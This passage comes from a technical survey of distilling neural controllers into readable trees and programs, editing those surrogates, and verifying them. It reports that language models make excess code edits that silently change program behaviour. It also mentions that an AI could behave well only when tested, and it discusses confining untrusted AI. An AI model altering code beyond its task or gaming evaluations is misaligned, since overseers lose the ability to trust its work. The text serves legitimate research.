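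DAgger requires more access than plain copying. The builder must query the original about situations the original did not reach by itself, so observation alone is not enough. The builder must also run unfinished surrogates, which usually requires a simulator.

Theorists disagree about how much these extra queries help. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no method can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can query the original, so DAgger cannot beat plain copying in that case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) finds a better guarantee for plain copying when the original follows one fixed rule throughout the run and the builder trains the surrogate to give high probability to the original's actions. The bound on the surrogate's performance loss then grows only linearly with T, and querying the original during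 the surrogate's runs brings no general improvement.

However, Foster and colleagues mainly study cases in which some policy of the chosen type matches the original exactly. A small tree can rarely match a neural network exactly, so their result gives little reason to skip DAgger when building a readable surrogate. They also suggest that queries may help in practice for reasons their theory leaves out. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites evidence that, for continuous actions such as steering angles, errors can grow exponentially rather than quadratically with the length of the run, and that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this.

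### VIPER

DAgger gives equal weight to every disagreement between the tree and the controller, although some have no effect on the score and others end the run. In the cart-pole experiment described earlier, two trees that matched the controller almost equally often earned very different scores. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) addresses this with an algorithm called VIPER, which gives more weight to situations where a wrong action does more harm.

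VIPER uses the original's Q-function. Q(s, a) is the total reward the original expects if it takes action a in situation s and then continues as usual. V(s) is the reward it expects if it follows its own choice from the start. The weight of a situation is the difference between the original's choice and the worst possible action:

weight(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

VIPER collects data as DAgger does. In each round, it draws a new sample from the data, choosing each situation with probability proportional to its weight, and trains a decision tree on it with CART. Suppose the data contain 99 situations in which the pole is nearly upright and a wrong push loses at most 0.1 points, and one in which the pole is about to fall and a wrong push loses 100. DAgger gives the last situation 1% of the weight, while VIPER gives it 91%.

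VIPER uses the controller's Q-function, but many controllers don't have one. For controllers that choose actions at random according to probabilities, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability instead. VIPER therefore needs more information from the original controller than DAgger does, and a black box that returns only its chosen action doesn't provide it.

The guarantee is

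J(surrogate) ≤ J(original) + T · ε + a constant

up to logarithmic factors. J is now the negative of the total reward, and ε is a training error that counts each disagreement by its weight. The factor u has disappeared from the formula, but only because the weights inside ε now do its work. The advantage is that a surrogate can make many cheap mistakes and still have a good bound, as long as it gets the critical situations right. DAgger's bound charges every mistake at the highest price. Strictly, the theorem covers a related algorithm, Q-DAgger, whose training loss must be convex. The loss for decision trees is not convex, so VIPER itself has no such guarantee.

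### Agreement and reward

Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show how badly agreement can mislead. In one version, the controller starts in room 0 of a corridor of 19 rooms, numbered from −9 to 9, and has a limit of 30 steps. A door in room −8 leads down to a prize of 30 points. Room 9, at the right-hand end, holds a prize of 29.5 points, and room −9, at the left-hand end, is empty. The game ends one step after the controller enters either end room. The original controller walks left to room −8 and goes down.

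A surrogate that always goes left agrees with the original in nine of the ten rooms it visits, but it walks past the door in room −8 and earns nothing. A surrogate that always goes right agrees with the original only in the last of the ten rooms it visits, yet it earns 29.5 points.

| Surrogate | Agreement on its own path | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 90% | 0 |
| Always right | 10% | 29.5 |

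A longer corridor makes the contrast more extreme. The Q-function ranks the two surrogates correctly. Going right from any of rooms 0 to 7 loses no reward, because the original could still turn round and reach the larger prize in time. The only loss is half a point, on the step from room 8 into room 9. The other surrogate's single wrong step, in room −8, loses all 30 points. In general, these losses add up to exactly the difference in expected reward between the original and the surrogate.

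This example also shows that reward is a limited measure, because the surrogate that always goes right would be a good replacement for the original but would explain it very badly.

### Trees for Pong and a running robot

The largest test of VIPER's advantage over DAgger used the Atari game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. The original was a neural network that played perfectly from screen images. The trees instead received a few numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity. Bastani and colleagues looked for the smallest tree that reached each score.

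| Score | Nodes needed with VIPER | Nodes needed with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's perfect tree is about a tenth the size of DAgger's. It doesn't replace the whole network, because other software still has to find the ball and the paddle in the image. The tree has 769 nodes, which is too many for most people to follow, so its smaller size helps more with automatic checking than with reading.

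On cart-pole, a tree with one test and two leaves earned a perfect score. The half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, was much harder. A tree with 9,757 nodes earned 4,014 points on it, 96% of the 4,189 earned by the neural network it copied, but that tree is too large for anyone to check by eye.

Newer trees can be just as unwieldy. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) extracts one tree per agent from a team of neural controllers. Each tree has about 1,800 tests when limited to 15 levels and about 4,200 when limited to 20. The study measures fidelity on 20,000 held-out records, but as the corridor example shows, this cannot replace checking how well the trees control the agents.

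Good features can keep a tree small. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, report that a shallow tree matched the performance of a neural controller for an inverted pendulum after they added a feature based on the physics of the task. A builder can also cut branches after extracting the tree. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) measures the reward after each cut, so the builder can see how much reward is lost.

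### Checking robustness

Trees are easier than networks to analyse automatically. One property Bastani and colleagues checked is robustness, which measures how far the inputs can shift before the action changes. At a situation s₀, it is the largest r for which

policy(s) = policy(s₀) whenever every input in s is within r of its value in s₀

To find how robust a tree's decision is, a program can calculate the distance from the input to the region of each leaf that gives a different answer, and take the smallest. In the simple loan surrogate, with each input divided by its range, an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt ratio of 0.3 is 0.1 from the refusals at an income of 40 and 0.2 from those at a debt ratio of 0.5. Changes of less than 0.1 therefore don't alter the decision.

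Bastani and colleagues timed this calculation at five random situations in Pong. They ran Reluplex, a tool for checking neural networks, at the same five for comparison.

| Policy | Time per situation |
|---|---|
| VIPER's tree, 769 nodes | under 3 seconds |
| DAgger's tree, 7,967 nodes | 36 to 40 seconds |
| Neural network | 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and one unfinished after an hour |

The tree's distances were also precise to within 0.00001, compared with 0.1 for the network. But the test used a separate network that took the same few input numbers as the trees, not the one VIPER had copied, so the times do not compare an original with its own surrogate. Reluplex dates from 2017, so the ratio may be different with current tools.

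A tree that plays well in tests may still lack other desirable properties. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree that played a simplified version of Pong perfectly in tests. An automatic check then found a starting position from which it could miss the ball, and the researchers repaired the tree. On cart-pole, both the network and the extracted tree kept the pole from falling in every test, but neither was stable, meaning that it reliably brought the pole back to rest upright. The reward did not depend on this. To get a stable tree, the researchers had to copy a controller designed with standard methods from control theory instead.

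### Programs with a sketch

A decision tree with a fixed output at each leaf is poorly suited to describing smooth control. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) instead represent the policy as a short program. The space of possible programs is enormous, so a person first supplies a sketch, which is a grammar that fixes the program's general form and leaves the details open.

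They tested the idea on a simulated racing car. Their sketch allows only PID controllers, a type engineers have long used, and if-then conditions for switching between them. A PID controller adds three terms. One depends on the current gap between a sensor reading and its target, another on the sum of recent gaps, and the last on how fast the reading is changing. The search has to find the conditions, sensors and constants.

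One of the programs it found controls acceleration:

acceleration = 3.97 · (target − r₀) + 0.01 · Σ (target − rᵢ) + 48.79 · (r₁ − r₀)

Here r₀ is the latest reading of engine speed, r₁ is the one before, and the sum covers the last five readings. The target is 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the centre of the track and 0.40 otherwise. If the engine speed has been steady at 0.42, the formula gives 0.08 in the centre, so the car speeds up, and −0.08 elsewhere, so it slows down. The program uses only two of the 29 available sensors.

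### Neurally directed search

Searching for the program with the highest reward is difficult, because a small change to a program can turn a good lap into a crash. Verma and colleagues therefore train a neural network to drive first and use it as a guide. Their algorithm, neurally directed program search, then works as follows:

1. It records the network's sensor readings and actions over one lap.
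2. It generates several programs that imitate these actions and starts from the one that earns the most reward.
3. It drives a lap with the current program, asks the network what it would have done at each step, and adds the answers to the records.
4. It tries programs with a similar structure, tunes their constants, and picks the one whose actions are closest to the network's on all the records.
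5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

Step 3 comes from DAgger, but this algorithm imitates the network only to find a program with a high reward. Verma and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, and gave each version 12 hours per track.

| Version | Lap time, CG-Speedway-1 | Lap time, Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| Full program search | 1:02 | 2:39 |
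| Without if-then conditions | 1:02 | 2:45 |
| Without the network as a guide | 2:07 | no program finished |
| Without the records from step 3 | no program finished | no program finished |
| Without the sketch | no program finished | no program finished |

The failure without step 3 is direct evidence of compounding error, because a program trained only on the network's own laps had no guidance once it drifted off the network's path. The method also depended heavily on the person who wrote the sketch. The if-then conditions made little difference, so most of the performance came from a type of controller that engineers already knew would work.

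The program was 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on Aalborg, but it steered much more smoothly and coped better with faulty sensors. When the two sensors it relies on went blank half the time, the program drove 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, while the network drove 21.

A later method, PROPEL, deals with the gap between what a network does and what a program can express. It trains the network to stay near the policies that the programming language allows, so that a program can imitate it.

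### Why the program transferred to new tracks

Verma and colleagues also tried each driver on two tracks it had not trained on. The programs completed all four of these tracks and the networks crashed on every one. This looked like strong evidence that programs generalise better, but Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly. They trained new networks with this reward:

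reward = β · V · cos θ − |V · sin θ| − V · |d|

V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track, and d is its distance from the centre line. The original experiments used β = 1. Rajabpour and colleagues set β to 0.5, which halves the reward for speed but leaves the penalties unchanged. The percentages show how many of the networks that had learned the training track also finished the new one.

| Track | Program | Network, β = 1 | Networks, β = 0.5 |
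|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:02 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| CG track 2 | 1:41 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:52 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:39 | 1:50 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:17 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:20 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

Most of the cautious networks therefore transferred too, and those trained on Aalborg were faster than the program on all three of their tracks. But training was unreliable. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete CG-Speedway-1 and 4 of 15 learned to complete Aalborg, so the 100% figures are based on four networks.

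Rajabpour and colleagues found something similar in Karel, a simple programming language for moving an agent around a grid. They compared networks with programs found by LEAPS, which learns a numerical map of possible programs and searches it for ones that earn a high reward. A simple network that received only limited observations, as the programs did, kept its perfect score on a much larger grid in four of five tasks, while the LEAPS programs did so in two. A readable surrogate may still be easier to check, but these results are a reason not to assume that being a program makes it work better in new situations.

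### The October 2026 paper on game strategies

*Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, October 2026) describes two ways to learn readable strategies. Its newest references date from 2023, so it is a poor guide to what current methods can do.

One method learns rules for choosing chess moves. Each rule names conditions on the position and suggests a move, such as one that leaves a piece attacking two others. The method uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover as many examples and as few counterexamples as possible. The researchers trained it on 1,297 moves by beginners and tested it on 100 more. The learned rules imitated the beginners better than random moves did, though random moves are a weak baseline.

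An earlier paper, *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* by Krishnan and Martens (2022), shows more clearly how far such rules are from strong play. It tested seven tactics on 325,830 positions. Five of them suggested better moves than random choice when a chess engine that imitates beginners evaluated the moves, but all seven did worse than random choice when Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, evaluated them. Krishnan and Martens note that a set of tactics is not a complete policy, because some positions match no tactic and others match several that suggest different moves.

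The other method in the 2026 paper writes Karel programs. A transformer trained on 50,000 sample programs builds each program one grammar rule at a time. Its best program scored higher than LEAPS's on four of six tasks, the same on one and lower on one. The transformer tried 28 to 63 programs per task, not counting the training programs, while LEAPS tried 295 to 30,278. Krishnan and colleagues do not report how much the transformer's results vary between runs, so small differences such as 0.66 versus 0.61 mean little.

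Neither method extracts a policy from a trained controller, because the chess rules imitate people and the Karel programs are selected for their reward. The researchers leave for future work whether players can understand the strategies or improve by using them.

### Programs written by language models

Much of the field now skips copying a controller. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 88 works on interpretable policies, of which 34 build a surrogate and 54 learn a policy that is readable from the start. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) explains that a language model can now propose the programs, replacing the hand-designed search steps in methods such as that of Verma and colleagues.

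*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses a language model to write programs that beat opponents in games with several players. The prompt can include the source code of the opponents' policies. *MEMENTO* (2026) evolves programs for robots in simulation and runs the best one on a physical robot arm.

In the broadest comparison, *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) gave ten language models a weak starting program for each of 27 control tasks and let them test and revise it. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 and the time needed to build and to test the policies for all the tasks. PPO is a standard method for training neural controllers.

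| | Best language model's programs (Claude Opus 5) | Neural networks trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 tasks | 0.728 | 0.656 |
| 11 tasks with discrete actions | 0.864 | 0.733 |
| 16 tasks with continuous actions | 0.633 | 0.603 |
| Time to build | 23 hours | 5.1 hours |
| Time to run the tests | 96 seconds | 147 seconds |

Five of the ten language models beat PPO, but the PPO networks were small and each had only one training run of at most a million steps, so longer training might close the gap. The choice of coding tool also greatly affected the language models' results. GLM-5.3 scored from 0.466 to 0.722 depending on the tool it used.

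The programs do not copy the actions of any trained controller, or of the language model that Zheng and colleagues call a teacher. They may be good replacements for a controller, but they cannot be used to predict what an existing one would do.

Recordings of an existing controller can still help a language model write a program. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) notes that comparing a program's actions with those from successful runs can reveal useful patterns, but does not show how much reward the program will earn. Its final evaluation therefore runs each program from new random starting conditions and hides the results from the coding agent, so the agent cannot tune the program to the test.

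## What an edit to a surrogate changes

A builder with a readable surrogate can change it by hand, for example by raising a threshold or deleting a rule. Whether this is safe depends on more than readability. A surrogate is editable if it passes three tests:

1. A person can find the part responsible for a given behaviour.
2. The person can predict which inputs a change to that part will affect.
3. The person can check that the outputs for all other inputs have stayed the same.

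### Four surrogates compared

A short rule list does well on all three tests, as long as the reader remembers that the order matters. Four rules, applied in order, reproduce the lender's system exactly:

1. If income is above 98, approve.
2. If the debt ratio is 0.5 or more, refuse.
3. If income is above 40, approve.
4. Refuse everyone else.

Swapping the first two rules removes the exception for high incomes, so 1% of applicants lose their loans even though no threshold has changed. Because there are only four rules, a reader can work this out on paper.

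The same edit can have different effects on two surrogates that give identical outputs. Both of the four-leaf trees that match the lender exactly have a leaf that approves applicants with incomes above 98. If an editor changes that leaf to "refuse" in the tree that tests the debt ratio first, 1% of applicants lose their loans, because only those with high debts reach the leaf. In the tree that tests for incomes above 98 first, the same change affects everyone with such an income, so 2% lose their loans, including people with hardly any debt.

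VIPER's 769-node tree for Pong has 385 leaves, and at least one of its paths has nine or more tests. Software can easily find the leaf that produced a single action, but a habit such as hesitating near the edge of the screen may involve dozens of leaves. Changing one leaf affects only the situations that reach it, whereas changing the test at the top can affect any situation. A program can compare the old and new trees exactly, leaf by leaf. But a changed action also leads the controller into situations it would not otherwise have met, so the game may go differently even where the two trees choose the same actions.

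In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) argue that trees like VIPER's can have too many rules to be interpretable. Their method turns a neural controller into a short Python program of nested if-else statements. A test in the program can compare two inputs, such as the positions of the ball and the paddle, replacing many single-input tests. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the neural controllers on six of eight Atari games, but they could not control two of the simulated robots, Walker2d and Hopper. Kohler and colleagues report that experts can edit the programs to correct controllers that learned the wrong goal in Atari games.

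An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

The lender's rule fits this form. An income above 40 earns one point, an income above 98 earns two, a debt ratio below 0.5 earns one, and two points are enough for approval. An editor can raise the lower income threshold to 45 by moving one step in the income curve. Everyone with an income between 40 and 45 loses a point, but only half of them lose a loan, because the system already refused those with debt ratios of 0.5 or more. The edit's effect on scores is therefore easy to predict, but its effect on decisions also depends on the other inputs.

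No single part of a distilled network holds a given behaviour, training it further to change that behaviour also changes weights that many other answers depend on, and the builder can check the result only on the inputs they try.

### Raising the income threshold

If the lender wants to raise the income threshold from 40 to 45, the builder of the simple surrogate only has to change one number. About 5% of applicants have incomes in that range and half of those have debt ratios below 0.5, so the edit changes 2.5% of all decisions from approval to refusal. The surrogate's other decisions stay the same, and its approval rate falls from 30% to 27.5%.

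But if the lender runs the edited surrogate in place of the original, 3.5% of decisions change. The extra 1% are the applicants with incomes above 98 and high debts, whom the surrogate has never approved. Write f for the original, h for the edited surrogate and E for the set of inputs that the editor means to change. Then

unintended difference = P( h(x) ≠ f(x) and x is not in E )

If the edit has no effect outside E, the unintended difference is at most the surrogate's disagreement rate before the edit, which is 1% here. That 1% is a small share of all decisions but more than a quarter of the decisions that change.

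The builder needs two comparisons to find both kinds of unintended change. Comparing the old surrogate with the edited one shows whether the edit changed decisions it shouldn't have. The builder owns both, so it is easy to run them on a million invented applicants. About 25,000 decisions should change, all for incomes between 40 and 45. But this comparison cannot reveal the missing exception, because neither version has it. To find it, the builder has to query the original system, and even a test that finds no mismatches doesn't prove there are none.

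Even a high-fidelity surrogate may lack the part the editor wants to change. The surrogate that tests house value instead of income matches 99% of past decisions, but it has no income threshold to raise. Raising its house-value threshold would make it refuse people for owning cheaper houses, whatever they earn.

### Three uses of an edited rule

The lender can leave the original model unchanged and either run the edited surrogate in its place or apply the edited rule to the original's outputs. The lender can also change the original by retraining it on answers that follow the edit.

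| | Income 43, debt ratio 0.3 | Income 99, debt ratio 0.7 | What the lender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before any edit | approved | approved | the original |
| Edited surrogate in its place | refused | refused | the edited surrogate |
| Edited rule over the original | refused | approved | the original and both versions of the rule |
| Retrained original | probably refused | depends on the training data | the training data and training program |

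*User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2022) describes an overlay for when a policy changes faster than anyone can collect new data, such as when a lender lowers its minimum age from 30 to 26. The system explains each prediction with a rule, the user edits the rule, and the system stores both versions. When a new case satisfies one version but not the other, the system alters the input and queries the original model again. For example, if the user had raised an income threshold to 45, the system would change an applicant's income from 43 to 39, and the original model would refuse the applicant. The edit can be a "soft constraint", which takes effect only if the original model's answer to the altered input agrees with it, or a "hard constraint", which determines the outcome regardless of that answer.

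The choice between soft and hard constraints matters when the original's decision also depends on other factors. Suppose the lender instead lowers the threshold to 35, and the original also refuses anyone who has recently defaulted on a loan. For a recent defaulter with an income of 37, the soft version queries the original with an income of 41 and still gets a refusal, while the hard version approves the loan. Hard constraints suit legal requirements, but they can override other things the original has learned, which soft constraints keep.

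Both the hard and soft versions can go wrong if the surrogate has misplaced the original's threshold. If the surrogate puts it at 42 instead of 40 and the user raises it to 45, the hard version refuses an applicant with an income of 43 but approves a poorer one with an income of 41, who meets neither the unedited rule nor the edited one and so keeps the original's approval. The soft version changes the first applicant's income from 43 to 41, which the original still approves, so the edit doesn't change the decision.

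Daly and colleagues simulated users instead of having people edit rules. The simulation used a set of rules learned from the whole of each dataset, including the fifth held back for testing, which probably inflates the results. They measured accuracy on four public datasets. The soft version generally improved on the underlying model between retrainings, and it usually beat the hard version. The hard version did better on tic-tac-toe, where fixed rules determine the answer, and when the underlying model had been trained on only 2% of the data. In the latter case, it soon overtook a model repeatedly retrained on small batches of new labels, while the soft version fell behind.

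### Retraining the original

*FROTE* (Alkan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) builds the edit into the original model by changing its training data. It can relabel past cases that contradict the edited rules. It then creates more cases that fit the rules by blending existing cases with their nearest neighbours, retrains the model, and keeps the new cases only if a combined score improves. The score measures agreement with the rules where they apply and performance on the original labels everywhere else.

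The researchers tested this on eight public datasets with three types of model, using randomly altered rules in place of real edits. Adding invented cases worked better than relabelling alone, especially when the training data contained no cases that the rules covered. Beyond a certain number, though, further invented cases reduced overall performance more than they improved agreement with the rules. A retrained model is not guaranteed to follow an edited rule exactly, so the lender might end up with an income threshold of 44 or 46, along with small changes elsewhere.

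Alkan and colleagues also compared retraining with the overlay. On the breast cancer and mushroom datasets, retraining raised the combined score (maximum 1) by 0.009 to 0.041. The soft overlay changed it by between −0.017 and 0.006, and the hard overlay lowered it by 0.15 to 0.24. The team suggests that the edited rules differed too much from the models for the overlay to work well. Part of the reason may be that the overlay reverses the decision for every case that fits the old rule but not the new one. This is correct when someone moves a threshold slightly, but it can wrongly reverse many decisions when a random alteration produces a very different rule. The overlay was designed for small adjustments, so this comparison is a harsh test of it.

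If the lender relabelled every past applicant with the edited surrogate's answers, the retrained original would learn the surrogate's error and refuse wealthy applicants with high debts. Relabelling only applicants with incomes between 40 and 45 would avoid this.

### A repair with a proof

The 31-node tree that VIPER extracted for a simplified version of Pong shows how a builder can check an edit for every input at once. In this game, a ball bounces off the top and sides of the screen, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom to keep it in play. The tree had played perfectly in tests, and Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that it would never miss the ball. They wrote the requirement as a formula:

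ball starts in the top half, and each step follows the game's rules and the tree's actions ⇒ ball returns to the top half within 40 steps

If this always holds, the same argument applies after each return, so the game never ends. Z3, a program that searches for values that break a formula, found a failing case in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it.

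The researchers examined this case and found a region where the tree took a clearly poor action. They added one node at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there, and Z3 then proved in less than five seconds that the edited tree never misses. Making the paddle slightly longer also removed the fault, but that changes the game rather than the surrogate.

The failing case did not occur with the original network, so this edit corrected an error in the copy and is not evidence that extracting a tree exposes the original's faults. Bastani and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the network has other failing cases. The proof covers only one requirement and assumes that the ball always has at least a certain vertical speed. The researchers could not repeat the proof for the Atari version of Pong because they had no exact model of how that game moves from one step to the next.

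### Edits by physicians and data scientists

When an edit reflects a person's judgement, there may be no formula to prove. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, an editor for additive models. It displays the curve for each input and lets the user flatten, smooth or drag part of it. Other panels show how the edit affects accuracy and which people it affects, and a history lets the user undo changes. The models in the study had learned from real outcomes, so they were not surrogates, but the editor would also work on an additive surrogate.

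A physician and several researchers used GAM Changer to edit a model that predicts whether patients will die of pneumonia. The model's risk curve dropped sharply after age 100, so the oldest patients appeared to have about the same risk as people 30 years younger. The team raised their predicted risk to that of slightly younger patients. In a sample of 5,000 records, the edit affected 28 patients and caused two new errors, both false alarms. Accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points among those 28 patients but by only 0.04 percentage points overall. An edit can therefore matter a great deal to a small group while barely changing overall accuracy. GAM Changer also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women.

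A drop in accuracy does not prove an edit is wrong. The same model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, probably because patients with asthma had received earlier and more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have denied them that care, so the team removed the effect of asthma. That edit could make the model less accurate on past records but safer to use. A drop in fidelity does not prove an edit is wrong either, because correcting a behaviour that the surrogate had copied faithfully necessarily lowers fidelity.

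The team also edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis. It smoothed out unexplained dips in the curve for body temperature and raised the predicted risk at very low blood pressures. Such readings are often measurement errors, but the physician preferred false alarms to missed cases. The team did not measure whether any of these edits helped patients. The models could also include up to ten terms that combine two inputs, so someone who edits the age curve has to check whether age also appears in one of those terms.

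Wang and colleagues then asked seven data scientists to try the editor on a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay their loans. All seven gave the editor the top rating for enjoyment, and its average rating for ease of use was 6.14 out of 7. They were volunteers who already worked with additive models, so this was a favourable group.

The participants disagreed about what to edit. The model predicted that applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than those with a little. Five participants thought this made sense, since people without debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the score for low debts anyway. One said that other inputs already covered experience, and the other said that people should not be penalised for having no debt. A third participant kept the trend but smoothed out small bumps in the curve, and a fourth wanted to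 consult finance experts first. Another participant was more cautious about editing by hand and thought it more objective to retrain the model until it learned the expected pattern.

### When a language model makes the edit

If the surrogate is a program, its owner may ask a language model to edit it. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured how much unnecessary code language models change. The researchers took 400 short Python functions that worked, averaging about ten lines, and put one or two small errors into each. The smallest repair was therefore known in advance, and it never touched more than two lines. They measured excess editing as

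excess = d(model's repair, broken code) − d(smallest repair, broken code)

Here d is the number of changes needed to turn one piece of code into the other, divided by the length of the longer one, with code measured in tokens such as names and operators.

In one case, changing a single line would have fixed the bug, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair. Across 50 combinations of model and settings, the average excess over the needed repair was 0.195. Models that could fix the bugs sometimes still changed more code than necessary. GPT-5.5, at its high reasoning setting, repaired 82.3% of the functions, but its excess was more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7.

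The extra code can also change what a program does. Zhu and colleagues looked at 530 repairs that passed their tests but contained a lot of extra code. In 34.7% of them, the model had changed the function's outputs or its effects on other data, which the researchers call "contract drift". In 64.2%, it had added broad checks or fallbacks that the repair did not need. A language model categorised these repairs, but five other models applied the categories consistently. In a separate check of 100 such repairs, a person judged the extra edits unnecessary in 82.3% of the cases clear enough to decide.

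Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess to 0.131 and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points. Reinforcement learning also helped. A small model rewarded for repairs that were both correct and small repaired 78.2% of functions containing types of error it had not seen in training, and its excess was only 0.05. The same model trained to imitate minimal repairs repaired only 45.8% of those functions.

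These tasks involved repairing artificial errors in short functions, so the percentages may not apply to a deliberate change in a surrogate's policy. But the risk is similar, because a language model asked to change the lender's threshold from 40 to 45 might also add a line that refuses anyone whose debt ratio is missing. Tests on complete records would not reveal the extra line, so the builder would have to read the changed code or include incomplete records when comparing the old and new versions.

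## Replacing a system in order to control it

A lender that runs an edited surrogate in place of its old system has taken control of decisions it could not control before. Some researchers propose the same step for powerful AI systems. Their argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can make the original obey reliably.
2. A surrogate can keep enough of the original's usefulness.
3. People can verify the surrogate, which means proving that it meets a written requirement on all inputs in a stated range.
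4. People can edit out the faults they find.
5. They can then remove the original or confine it.

### The case for verified code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, give the most ambitious version of this argument. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and they propose that people should generally not deploy it as a neural network. Their plan has three steps:

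1. AI systems discover useful algorithms and knowledge, as neural networks already do when they learn.
2. AI systems turn these into proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification.
3. A worldwide standard makes powerful computer hardware refuse any code without such a proof.

People control the specification and the proof checker, and AI can write everything else. Nobody has to trust the AI or understand its code. This works because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker for one widely used system takes only 300 lines of Python.

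Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, illustrates this kind of replacement with spaceflight. If the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the method as code, which they would then verify, rather than send him up to steer. Tegmark reports that AI systems given a specification wrote both a program and a valid proof in 82% of attempts in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. On tasks that supplied the program and required only the proof, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% within a year.

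These figures are encouraging, but they come from a different task than copying. The AI started with a specification that a person had written, so the results do not show that it can extract what a neural network has learned.

### What tests cannot promise

The premise that nobody can reliably control the original system rests mostly on the limits of testing. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that users bypassed ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though testers had spent months evaluating it. They add that a system might detect when it is being tested and behave well only then.

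One objection is that a system without a guarantee may still be reliable enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles without help, and conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That is slightly optimistic, since the 3/n bound given earlier supports a limit of about three failures per million miles.

They reply that any such figure holds only if conditions stay the same. If other drivers learn to cut in front of self-driving cars, the million miles are no longer much evidence of how the cars will perform. They expect the use of powerful AI to create unfamiliar conditions. The premise is therefore strongest for systems that attackers will probe or in which a single failure would be intolerable. A lender, by contrast, could probably accept a system that was wrong once in 10,000 decisions in tests.

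The surrogate's builder also has to learn from a system they do not trust. A surrogate usually leaves out rare hidden behaviour, which is an advantage here, but a high-fidelity surrogate reproduces any fault in the original's ordinary answers. Such a fault remains unless a requirement forbids it or a person notices it.

### Keeping what the network learned

Tegmark and Omohundro expect a verified replacement to perform as well as the original. They argue that neural networks are powerful because of how they learn. A small change to a weight changes the output smoothly, so training can calculate which way to adjust each weight, whereas a search through possible Python programs has no such guide. Once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary software can run it just as efficiently.

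This may be right about running an algorithm, but it leaves out the difficulty of finding one in the network. A trained network is already a program, a very long list of multiplications and additions. Copying the list into Python would lose no performance, but the copy would be no easier to verify. A useful replacement needs a structure that people or software can reason about, and some of what a network has learned may have no such version. When Huang and colleagues translated small transformers exactly into code, the result was far too long to read.

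Tegmark conjectures that neural networks will be able to export a larger fraction of their skills as they become more intelligent. He compares them with cats, which cannot write down any of their skills, and people, who can write down a modest fraction of theirs. If he is right, the most capable systems would be the easiest to replace with code. He offers no measurements to support this.

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI may need to reach the level of AGI before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, which some researchers think would be too late. As an alternative, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that a second AI could read the first one's weights and write the code, as MIPS did for very small networks. Someone who can only query the first AI could not use this method.

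### Proving that something never happens

A controller's safety requirement is often that something must never happen, however long the controller runs. No simulation can show this, because every simulation stops. A proof can, if it finds an inductive invariant, which is a set of situations that meets three conditions:

1. It includes every possible starting situation.
2. It includes no unsafe situation.
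3. From any situation in the set, one step of the program leads to another situation in the set.

A program that starts inside such a set never leaves it. Suppose a trolley starts within 1 metre of the centre of a track and must never go more than 3 metres from it. The controller's action is the distance the trolley moves in one step. If the trolley is at position x, the program moves it by −1.5x, so the next position is

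x′ = x − 1.5x = −0.5x

Each step halves the trolley's distance from the centre. The positions within 2 metres of the centre are therefore an inductive invariant, and the trolley always stays safe.

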